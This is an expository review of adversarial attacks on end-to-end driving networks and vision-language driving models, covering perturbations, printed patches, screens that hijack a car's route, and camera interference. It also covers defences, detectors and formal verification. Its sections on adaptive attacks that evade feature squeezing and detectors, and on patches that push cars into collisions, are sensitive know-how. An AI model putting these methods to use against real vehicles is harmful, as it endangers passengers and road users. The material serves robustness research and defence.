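A better search can make a fixed pattern much more powerful. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; manuscript dated 2023) computed one pattern per driving video to disrupt steering and acceleration together. On seven simulated videos, with changes of at most two brightness steps, the patterns turned the steering of two networks to the right by 29.2° and 25.6° on average. FGSM, which tailors its pattern to each frame but computes it in a single step, turned the steering by only 1.0° and 0.7°. Testing with FGSM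 alone would have made both networks seem nearly immune.

On seven real videos, with a third network and changes of up to five brightness steps, the fixed patterns shifted the steering angle by only 3.5° on average. That network also used images of motion, which the attack did not change. Zhang and colleagues scored each pattern on the same 15 to 66 recorded frames they had built it from, so the results don't show whether it would work on a new stretch of road.

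### Five attacks against four defences

*An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested defences as well as attacks. It used three steering networks trained on real Udacity recordings: Epoch, one in the style of PilotNet, and one adapted from the image classifier VGG16. An attack counted as successful if it shifted the steering command by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

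A five-step gradient-sign attack succeeded on 16% to 59% of images, depending on the network. The other four attacks succeeded on 91% to 100%. Two of them used a general-purpose optimiser to find the perturbations, and two trained a second network to generate them. In each pair, one attack tailored the perturbation to each image and the other used one pattern for all images. These success rates aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the generator attacks could change a value by up to 0.3 of the full range, while the gradient-sign attack ran at a strength of 0.01.

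The attacks above all relied on access to the network's weights. When Deng and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and tried them on another, about 4% succeeded on average and at most 30%. They advise manufacturers to keep their networks' designs confidential, but note that other researchers have extracted such details from deployed models.

The first defence they tried, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training data, much as Shen and colleagues added corrupted ones. In its full form, the attack runs inside the training loop:

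minimise over the weights: the average over images x of [ the largest loss at x + δ, for any allowed δ ]

In each training round, an attack looks for the change to each image that most increases the network's error under the current weights, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A ten-step attack makes each round take roughly eleven times as much computation. Deng and colleagues used less computation by adding a fixed set of attacked images to the training data and retraining. The table gives their results for the PilotNet-style network, whose typical error on unaltered images was 0.1055 before retraining.

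| Attack | Success before | Success after training on that attack | Error on unaltered images after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 31.8% | 12.0% | 0.1119 |
| Optimiser, tailored to each image | 99.3% | 90.3% | 0.1119 |
| Optimiser, one pattern for all | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1144 |
| Generator, tailored to each image | 99.5% | 99.8% | 0.1118 |
| Generator, one pattern for all | 96.4% | 89.5% | 0.1162 |

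Only the weakest attack became much less effective. The others probably remained largely effective because retraining taught the network to handle the earlier perturbations but also changed its weights and hence its gradients, so a new attack finds different perturbations.

Ordinary error rose by 6% to 10% on this network, while the change on the other two ranged from a 13% fall to a 7% rise. When adversarial training does work, it can be expected to raise ordinary error. Suppose a distant lane line is only four brightness steps lighter than the road. An attacker who may change each brightness value by four steps can erase the line, so a network whose steering command must stay steady under every such change can't use it.

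The other three defences had gaps too. Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs and some of its internal values, which smooths the gradients. It cut the gradient-sign attack's success on Epoch from about 60% to near 10% and weakened the tailored optimiser attack, but did little against the other three attacks. A hardware monitor checked for the extra computing needed by an attack running on the car's own computer. It could detect the two attacks that compute gradients for each frame, because they raised the graphics processor's load by 17% to 36%, but a pattern prepared in advance adds almost no load.

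Feature squeezing did best. It makes a coarser copy of the image, with fewer colour levels and some smoothing, and raises an alarm if the network's steering on the copy differs by more than a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 caught nearly all attacks but raised the false alarm rate to 40%.

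### Attacks that take the defence into account

These defences were tested against attacks designed for an undefended network. An adaptive attack is computed to defeat the defence as well. Against feature squeezing, the attacker looks for a change that survives the coarsening, so that the network steers wrongly on both copies and the comparison shows no difference. Against a detector that is itself a neural network, the attacker adds the detector's alarm score to the quantity being minimised. Smoothed gradients make a harmful change harder to find, but the change may still exist, and the attacker can look for it using a different network's gradients. The defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as they like.

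Deng and colleagues knew of an adaptive attack on feature squeezing but chose not to run it, because it needed 20 to 30 seconds per image on small pictures of handwritten digits and they considered that unrealistic against a moving car. This is a fair objection to attacks computed frame by frame, but it doesn't apply to fixed patterns, which an attacker can prepare over days. They also recommend using several defences together, but the 2017 paper they cite for the adaptive attack, *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* by Warren He and colleagues, challenges that approach.

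Work on larger driving models also lacks a proved bound, which is the only thing that would rule out attacks nobody has tried yet. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) extends adversarial training to systems with several jointly trained parts. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models through their text input, found that cleaning up the text removed much of the danger, but acknowledges that this defence does not address adaptive or image-based attacks.

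### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Many of the newer systems that output a path use the camera images to score a fixed list of candidate paths, then choose the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores 5.1 and a path into the car ahead scores 5.0, an image change that shifts the difference by a little over 0.1 can make the output jump from the safe path to the one into the car.

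Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, exploited this with an attack called DERAIL. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so during the attack they replaced it with an average of all the paths, weighted heavily towards high scores. They then used PGD to push that average path forwards, sideways and into abrupt changes of speed. The attack changed only the front camera's image, by at most eight brightness steps per value. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded traffic, and compared it with DP-Attacker, an earlier attack that had the same budget but was designed to raise the planner's training loss. The table gives the share of scenes where the planner was at fault in a collision.

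| Planner | No attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

GTRS-Dense would have looked robust if it had been tested only with DP-Attacker. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also include learned predictions of collisions and road departures in their scores, but this didn't protect them, presumably because those predictions rely on the same altered image. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a separate safety check between the chosen path and the controls. Such a check would be most useful if it had information from another sensor.

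The collision figures are more informative than the paper's headline success rate of 100%, because a patch of random texture also scored 100% on one planner without changing the collision rate. NAVSIM uses recorded traffic, which can't react to the car, so it doesn't show how an attack would affect a whole drive.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, during whole drives on ten routes in the CARLA simulator. The attack compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code, and uses an image generator to redraw the scene, rather than adding a pattern to the pixels. The result looks more natural than a PGD image. It scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while PGD scored 0.56.

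Applying the attack once every ten frames cut average route completion from 100% to 17.3%, with an off-road rate of 40.1%. PGD cut completion to 23.1%, with an off-road rate of 16.3% but more collisions. Completion alone can be misleading, because another attack, which recoloured the images, cut it to zero by making the car stand still on every route.

Each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute on a high-end graphics card. That delay is workable in a simulator but too long on the road, so Zeng and colleagues propose altering only a few critical frames or preparing the changes in advance.

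They also say the attack requires only the knowledge that the target contains a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. But the method uses gradients from the target's own image-processing layers. A fairer test of the claim is to compute the images on one system and try them on another. When images computed on SimLingo were tried on TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar, 12.8% succeeded. In the other direction, 46.7% succeeded, but all six attacks in that comparison scored between 45% and 51%, including some that work on very different principles. Without a figure for random changes of similar size, it is hard to know how many of these successes the attacks caused. Closed-loop evidence of any kind is still scarce, as noted in *AD²* (2026), which tests end-to-end driving systems in closed loop with black-box attacks, including one that adds ghost objects to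 the image.

Some digital attacks on newer systems usually fail. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a PGD attack across the whole image succeeded only 7% of the time, against 54% for adversarial textures on vehicles. The paper attributes this to the models attending mainly to roads and vehicles, so most of the altered pixels have little effect. The attack's goal, which was to distort the model's internal features, may have contributed just as much to the low success rate. When Bouzidi and colleagues tried an attack of that type on DiffusionDrive, the collision rate barely moved from 1.0%, whereas DERAIL reached 38.4% with the same budget.

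### Why an attacker inside the car would bother with pixels

Most of these attacks assume that someone can rewrite the camera image before the network receives it. Chernikova and colleagues describe how an attacker might do this by taking over one of the car's electronic control units. The car's internal network doesn't check who sent a message, so that unit can pass off its own images as the camera's. But an attacker in this position could presumably also send false steering commands, which wouldn't require computing gradients.

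In reply, Deng and colleagues argue that the driver or the car's own systems could detect direct interference with the controls, or a feed of obviously false pictures, while a faint perturbation looks normal. I find this only partly convincing as a general defence of the threat model, since a swerve is still noticeable even if the perturbation hides its cause.

Making the changes hard to see might matter more after a crash, when the recorded images would look ordinary and the network would appear to have steered wrongly by itself. An attacker may also find camera images easier to alter than steering messages, if the manufacturer protects the messages better.

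These attacks measure the worst case. Bouzidi and colleagues say they assumed full access because a defender should plan against the strongest attacker. Any harmful image an attack finds is a counterexample to a claim of robustness, whether or not anyone could have fed that image to a real car.

A counterexample doesn't show how often a failure will occur, however. Sensor noise will practically never line up the signs of tens of thousands of pixel changes by accident, so a collision rate of 50% under attack can't be used to estimate the crash rate in ordinary driving. But given that result, engineers can't assume a small change in the image will cause only a small change in the steering. The objection that an attacker needs access to the car's computers doesn't apply to every attack, since an attacker can print a patch or interfere with the camera's signal without it.

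## Attacks through the road scene and the camera hardware

An attacker can put a poster beside the road or tape on the road for the camera to record, or disturb the camera itself with sound or radio waves. Neither method gives the attacker control over individual pixels, so these attacks are usually considerably weaker than editing the image directly.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

A digital attack can fit a new pattern to every frame, but a printed pattern stays the same while its image grows, slides towards the edge of the frame and changes shape as the car approaches. At PilotNet's four pixels per degree, a panel one metre wide is about 8 pixels across from 30 m away and 23 from 10 m, so much of the detail visible at 10 m is lost at 30 m. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and printed colours look different in sunshine and at dusk. The pattern also has to work for many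 consecutive frames, because a wrong command in only one will usually have little effect. A car at 85 km/h covers the last 80 m before a billboard in 3.4 seconds, or 34 frames at ten a second.

A patch covers only part of the picture, but the attacker can change that part drastically because a poster doesn't have to be invisible. Under the linear estimate used for digital attacks, changing 1% of the values by 100 brightness steps would shift the steering command as far as changing all of them by one step, if the gradients were equal everywhere. The estimate is very rough for changes this large. The patch's position also matters, because PilotNet responds mostly to lane lines and road edges, so a roadside poster is likely to affect steering less than a mark on the road.

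Attackers usually deal with changing views through Expectation over Transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. It replaces the harm done in one image with an average:

maximise over the pattern: the average over viewing conditions of [ the harm when the camera sees the pattern under those conditions ]

The computer draws the conditions at random from a chosen range of distances, angles and brightness levels. The search can use gradients, as digital attacks do. The resulting pattern is normally weaker in any single view than one designed for that view alone, and it may fail in conditions outside the chosen range.

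### Billboards, road patches and stickers

*DeepBillboard* (2018) aimed this kind of attack at steering networks. It computed a picture for a roadside billboard that would shift the steering consistently over a series of frames taken from different distances and angles. In the physical tests, the effect depended heavily on the light, so an attacker could not have relied on it without choosing the weather. One design shifted the steering by 26.4 (presumably degrees) at dusk, but only 8.9 in sunshine and 4.9 under cloud. A second design pushed the steering the other way, with the largest shift in sunshine (15.5) and the smallest at dusk (8.5). PhysGAN (Kong, Guo, Li and Liu, 2020) also targeted steering networks with roadside posters, but used a trained generator network to design them.

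Other well-known road attacks targeted lane detectors, which are networks that find the lane lines and pass them to separate software that works out the steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) studied automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function built this way. Its attack disguises the pattern as dirt on a patch of repaired road. The real lane lines remain visible on the patch, and the dirt must be darker than the lines, so a person still sees the correct lane.

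A year earlier, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) had described a cruder method that worked on a real car. The researchers placed stickers on the road, Autopilot mistook them for lane markings, and the Tesla moved into the oncoming lane. Three stickers were enough, according to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the stickers were placed where the road had no lane line. It also mentions another experiment, in which a drone projected false lane lines at night and misled a Tesla Model S. It describes drawn lines as less effective than the dirty patch but more worrying because they are so easy to deploy. The dirty patch requires access to the network's weights and a fair amount of work on the road.

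These lane-detector results apply only partly to steering networks. A steering network also learns to rely on lane lines, so false ones might well mislead it. But a dirt pattern computed against one lane detector may not affect it. To defend a lane detector, engineers can compare its output with a map before the car acts on it, but a steering network has no such intermediate result to check.

Tesla replied that the sticker test was "not a real-world concern", because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This answer depends on an attentive driver, so it wouldn't apply to a driverless car.

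Tencent Keen Security Lab also broke into a Tesla's Autopilot system and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, without altering any images. This worked even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018.

### Patches against vision-language driving models

Newer attacks target models that take camera images and recommend a driving action in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patch attacks on three open models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch fills a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a roadside billboard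 is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

With the patches in place, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% in normal conditions. At the crossing, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of attacked frames but recommended accelerating in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%. It may therefore have sometimes detected the pedestrian and recommended accelerating anyway, but the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", which would also match a description like "no pedestrians ahead".

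The attack was black-box, but it used about 6,000 queries per patch. That many queries are easy to make to an open model and much harder to make to one that runs only inside a customer's car. An attacker might instead build the patch on an open model and hope it also works on the one in the car. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with the same three models. The table shows how often each patch produced the unsafe recommendation at the crossing.

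| Patch built for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The paper summarises these results as transfer rates of 73% to 91%, where a transfer rate is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was built for. By that definition, the LeapVAD patch's transfer rate on OmniDrive should be 101%, but the paper reports 85%, so the raw percentages are safer to use. A single patch built for all three models succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. Combining several models' predictions lowered the success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

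These rates are far higher than the 4% average that Deng and colleagues found when they transferred digital perturbations between steering networks. Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the weakness to the image-processing part of each model and suggest that related designs have the same weakness. But their normal runs had no patch, and an ordinary advertisement would have been a better comparison. If any large, bright panel disrupts these models, a patch built for one would seem to transfer well to the others even if its pattern contributed little. They also ran only five trials of each combination.

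In the 2026 study, Fernandez and colleagues report that failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, and conclude that waiting for several frames to agree would not help. However, the highway figures do not fit the described set-up. Frames were taken every half second from the moment the patch became visible, 80 m away. At 85 km/h this gives about seven frames, yet the paper reports 8 to 12 per approach and an average run of 7.8 failed frames for LeapVAD. The speed, the distance or the sampling interval must have differed from the paper's description.

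Both studies describe their tests as closed-loop, but their results are counts of written recommendations and don't show where a car would have gone. The patch search also varied brightness by at most 10%, a narrow range given how differently the DeepBillboard designs performed in sunshine and at dusk.

Defences are at an early stage. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that sorts images into three groups: clean, altered by a local patch, and altered faintly across the whole picture. The defence masks patches in grey and responds to whole-image changes by adding corrective words to the model's instructions. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against whole-image changes. The 4.89% improvement highlighted in the abstract is exactly the sum of these two averages, so it would be a poor guide to the benefit against either kind of attack.

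### One patch for every scene, or a screen that changes

Bouzidi and colleagues also made a patch version of DERAIL. They computed one patch for all scenes and pasted it onto a nearby vehicle in recorded images, covering about half of the vehicle's outline. The table shows the share of scenes where the planner was at fault in a collision, and its last column repeats the digital results for comparison.

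| Planner | No patch | Random texture | DERAIL patch | DERAIL digital attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 25.8% |

The patch and digital tests started from different collision rates, so the increases are the better comparison. The patch raised the collision rate by 1 to 12 percentage points, while the digital attack raised it by 18 to 39. The patch made hardly any difference on GTRS-DP. The random texture also had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the computed pattern caused the increase on the other three planners.

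In a separate test on one recorded drive, the patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%. Every collision rate in that test is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests that the test used only 12 scenes and that the increase was two collisions.

The patch mainly made planners drive into the vehicle ahead. The share of scenes in which they left the road rose by about one percentage point at most, and on DiffusionDrive it fell. The digital attack had raised that share to 60% on GTRS-DP. The patch therefore seems to endanger braking and following distance more than steering. The patch attack was also white-box, and the patch was never printed or captured by a real camera.

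A screen can change its pattern as the view changes, so no single pattern has to work for every view. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the target vehicle. Their system, JackZebra, monitors how the target responds and switches between patterns prepared in advance. It is designed to lead the target to a different destination while it still obeys traffic rules, so a passenger who doesn't know the city might not notice.

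In CARLA, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 pairs of intended and hijacked routes, or 87%. Sun and colleagues tested it on SimLingo and on TCP, an older end-to-end driving system, and ran a physical test with a DonkeyCar, a small model car. The attacker doesn't need to know the planned route or see the target's outputs, but the stronger version of the attack requires the network's weights or a similar model.

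This attack works only if the target drives normally, so checks for swerves or imminent collisions might never trigger. Comparing the car's satellite position with its planned route would be more useful, provided that the car treats an unexplained departure from the route as a fault instead of planning a new route from its current position.

### Sound and radio waves aimed at the camera

Some cameras steady the image with motion sensors. Poltergeist, an attack published by Ji, Cheng and colleagues in 2021, uses sound to make those sensors register movement that isn't there. The stabiliser then corrects for the false movement and blurs the picture. A camera without such a stabiliser would not be vulnerable to this attack. Electromagnetic interference can disturb the signal between the image sensor and the image processor, leaving coloured strips across the picture.

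*AD²*, from February 2026, measured what such damage does to a whole drive. In CARLA, it tested two driving systems, TransFuser and InterFuser, which combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The researchers imitated the acoustic attack by blurring the camera images and the electromagnetic one by adding coloured strips. A third, purely digital attack added faint traces of objects that weren't there, with changes of at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. The attacker could neither query the driving systems nor see their weights.

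The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. CARLA supplied 20 frames a second, and the researchers altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table gives the scores in that order.

| Attack | TransFuser | InterFuser |
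|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, up to 4 steps | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8 steps | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100 / 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |

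Continuous blur severely impaired both systems. TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and stopped making progress after 65% of the route. InterFuser covered only 9% of the route and was on average 5.1 m from the centre of its lane, against 0.14 m without an attack. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 99% in driving score, comes from these runs. Continuous strong interference also cut TransFuser's score by more than 99%, but in that case the car committed no offence and got stuck after 0.26% of the route, about three metres.

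Even an intermittent attack that blurred every eleventh frame, roughly twice a second, caused TransFuser to collide twice and score 36. InterFuser scored 70 under the same attack, only four points below its normal run.

The pattern is much less clear for attacks other than continuous blur. Altering every fourth frame was sometimes worse than altering every frame, and sometimes had no effect. Five of the 36 attacked runs matched or beat the same system's normal score. InterFuser normally drove so cautiously that it ran out of time at 74% of the route, but it finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs. *AD²* credits InterFuser's built-in safety controller for its smaller losses. This may be right, but each entry in the table appears to be a single run, which isn't enough to confirm it.

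All the runs used the same 1,130 m route in dense traffic, where a slightly different command can change what the surrounding cars do later. Repeating each setting many times on several routes would show how much of the variation comes from the attacks.

The results are also more informative about collisions than about lane keeping. The average cross-track error, the sideways distance between the centre of the vehicle and the centre of the lane, exceeded 0.4 m in only three of the 36 attacked runs. These were the two continuous-blur runs and the TransFuser run under continuous strong interference.

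The attacks left the lidar untouched, so both systems still had accurate distance measurements when they failed. This suggests that they hadn't learned to disregard a damaged camera image. The study didn't test either system without lidar, so it doesn't show how much worse a camera-only steering network would do.

### A detector that was right every time

*AD²* also presents a detector, a small separate network that compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive frames. Real scenes change smoothly over a twentieth of a second and look consistent from neighbouring cameras, while altered images often don't. The detector labels each frame as normal or as one of the three attacks. Trained on one route and tested on another, it labelled all 4,450 examples correctly. An earlier and much larger detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1%.

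Perfect accuracy on 1,780 normal examples is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, even if the examples were independent. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean one false alarm about every 30 seconds. The normal images also came from the same simulator as the training images, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would mistake rain on the lens or a vibrating mount for an attack.

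The more serious limitation is that the detector was trained on all three kinds of attack. Two general anomaly detectors that were not trained on them recognised every blurred image but missed every ghost-object image, and they flagged nearly all normal images as attacks. The trained detector might therefore also miss an unfamiliar attack. The study did not test adaptive attacks either. The researchers argue that these would need very precise sound or radio patterns, which is plausible for the hardware attacks but much less so for the digital one. They left the car's response to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller and parking safely, to future work.

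### Simulations, real cars and real attackers

Much of the evidence for physical attacks on end-to-end driving systems comes from simulators and recorded images. Fernandez and colleagues argue that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, but the two studies they cite are PhysGAN and a 2017 paper on image classifiers. They also call for tests with physical displays on a closed course. *AD²* starts from an already damaged image for the acoustic and electromagnetic attacks, so it doesn't show whether an attacker at the roadside could damage the camera's image as the car drives past.

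The best-known demonstrations on full-size cars are the Tesla experiments with stickers and projected lines. They exploited lane recognition in a driver-assistance system from before Tesla moved to an end-to-end network. They show that false markings can move a real car into the wrong lane, which a simulation cannot establish, but they don't provide a failure rate for today's steering networks. The DeepBillboard tests are more relevant to end-to-end steering, and their main finding may be how much the results varied with the light.

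The studies don't show whether anyone has used such an attack maliciously on a public road, because they describe researchers' own experiments rather than searches for incidents. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab's report, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the report's research. This is some evidence that such attacks were rare, but it comes from the manufacturer, covers only the methods in that report and is now seven years old.

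A successful attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators could find a poster or a sticker if they returned to the site in time and knew what to look for. Sound and radio interference might leave only blurred or striped frames, which look much like an ordinary camera fault.

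## Calculating a guaranteed range for the steering angle

An attack that fails to change the steering command may have been too weak. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, warns that relying on tests with such attacks brings "a false sense of trustworthiness". The alternative is to calculate lower and upper bounds on the steering command that hold for every picture in the perturbation set. There are too many pictures to test one at a time. If each of a picture's 39,600 values can rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible pictures has nearly 18,900 digits.

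### Passing ranges through the network

Bound propagation avoids this problem by sending ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, its lowest total is −5 (at a = 0 and b = 2) and its highest is 3 (at a = 1 and b = 0). Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative totals with zero, so this unit's output lies between 0 and 3. Doing the same for every unit, layer by layer, produces a range for the steering command and takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network normally.

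The range is always safe, but it is often far too wide. A function with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show why:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the sum. But the sum equals the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x.

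The loss compounds in a deep network. If every input to a unit can vary by r in either direction, the unit's total can vary by r times the sum of the sizes of its weights. If that sum is 5 for every unit, an uncertainty of 1/255 in the pixels can grow to 5⁸/255, or about 1,500, after eight layers. The network's useful outputs lie within a few thousandths of zero. In reality, much of this growth would cancel, because a pixel can't be bright for one unit and dark for its neighbour.

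### Replacing the ReLU with straight lines

CROWN, a method published in 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs. Instead of a lowest and a highest number for each unit, it uses two straight lines that enclose the ReLU. If the unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. That gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives f(x) ≤ 1. The lower lines, αx and −αx, add up to 0, so f(x) ≥ 0. The resulting range, [0, 1], is exact.

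The lower limit depends on using the same α for both units. With α = 0 for one and α = 1 for the other, it would drop to −1, which is still valid but less useful. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the range.

For a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output. The steering command is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To get an upper limit, CROWN replaces each of those units with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of units one layer further back, and the procedure repeats until only the pixels remain:

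f(x′) ≤ A₁x′₁ + A₂x′₂ + … + Aₙx′ₙ + B, for every x′ in the perturbation set

If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the right-hand side can exceed its value at the original picture by at most ε × (|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |Aₙ|). This is the formula for the attacker's largest shift, with the coefficients A in place of the gradients. Unlike the gradients, which describe the network close to a single picture, the coefficients give a limit that holds across the whole set. For very small ε, the shift from the attack can nearly equal the bound, but the gap between them usually widens as ε grows.

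They diverge because some units can be on for some pictures in the set and off for others. A unit whose total is always positive passes that total on, and one whose total is always negative outputs zero, so neither needs an approximation. Only a unit whose total can be either positive or negative needs one. In the example, the upper line is at 0.5 when z = 0, although the ReLU is at 0. A bigger perturbation set leaves more of these units and widens the gap at each of them. The two gaps in the example happened to cause no harm, but such gaps add up across many layers.

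### Exact methods, and what a failed proof means

An exact method leaves no such gaps. It determines whether any input that meets an input condition produces an output that meets an output condition, which is how *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) defines the problem. The output condition describes what should never happen. For a steering network, the input condition could be that every pixel value is within ε of its value in a recorded picture x, and the output condition that the command exceeds f(x) + τ. A second check covers commands below f(x) − τ. If no picture meets the conditions in either check, the network is robust at x with tolerance τ. Otherwise, the method returns a picture that does.

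An exact answer is possible because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Once each unit is assigned to one piece, the whole network is a single linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can then find its largest output. However, thirty units that could be on either piece allow up to 2³⁰ assignments, or about a billion. PilotNet has about 107,000 hidden units, although many of them would stay on one piece throughout a small perturbation set.

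Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays these decisions as long as possible. It solves the linear constraints while letting some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs those units, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repairs keep failing. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method, including Reluplex and its successor Marabou, is fast on every network. Elboher and colleagues describe the problem as becoming exponentially harder with network size.

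Their own remedy is to verify a smaller network first. They merge units so that the small network's output is never below the original's. If the small network stays under the limit, so does the original. If it doesn't, they run the input that exceeded the limit through the original network. If the original stays under the limit on that input, the counterexample was spurious, and they undo some of the merging and try again. On a set of aircraft networks, this made Marabou considerably faster in most cases.

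Most of the leading tools now combine the two approaches in a scheme called branch and bound. They calculate a quick bound, and if it is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into two smaller ones and calculate a bound for each. After one split, even interval arithmetic finds the correct range in the example. The second ReLU is always zero for x between 0 and 1, and the first is always zero for x between −1 and 0, so the sum lies in [0, 1] in both cases. A tool can drop any part that it has proved safe, and it can stop once it finds a counterexample.

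Splitting the input range works well when a network has only a few inputs. With 39,600 inputs, halving each range once would give 2³⁹⁶⁰⁰ parts, so tools for image networks usually split instead on whether a unit is on or off.

A run can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout leaves the question open, and a different tool or another hour of computing might settle it either way.

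The value of a guarantee also depends on which inputs it covers. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to check a network that parks a simulated Audi from 61 lidar distances and some signals from the car. They defined six dangerous combinations of throttle, brake, steering and gear, such as strong acceleration to the left with another car there, and confirmed that the network produced none of them. But they checked only three recorded moments from successful parking manoeuvres, apparently with no range around them. If so, running the network once on each input would have answered the same question.

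Bellotti and colleagues then added random noise and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one test, 11% of the noisy inputs led to a dangerous command. This measurement is useful, but it proves nothing about the inputs they didn't sample. With heavy noise the car often stayed still, which they attribute to the large penalties for collisions in training. That may be so, but they also note that strong noise pushed the inputs outside the range used in training, where nothing had constrained the output, so the safe behaviour could be partly luck. They leave proofs over a range of inputs to future work.

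### What the verification contests can solve

Researchers compare these tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The tools run on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to CROWN, won both years.

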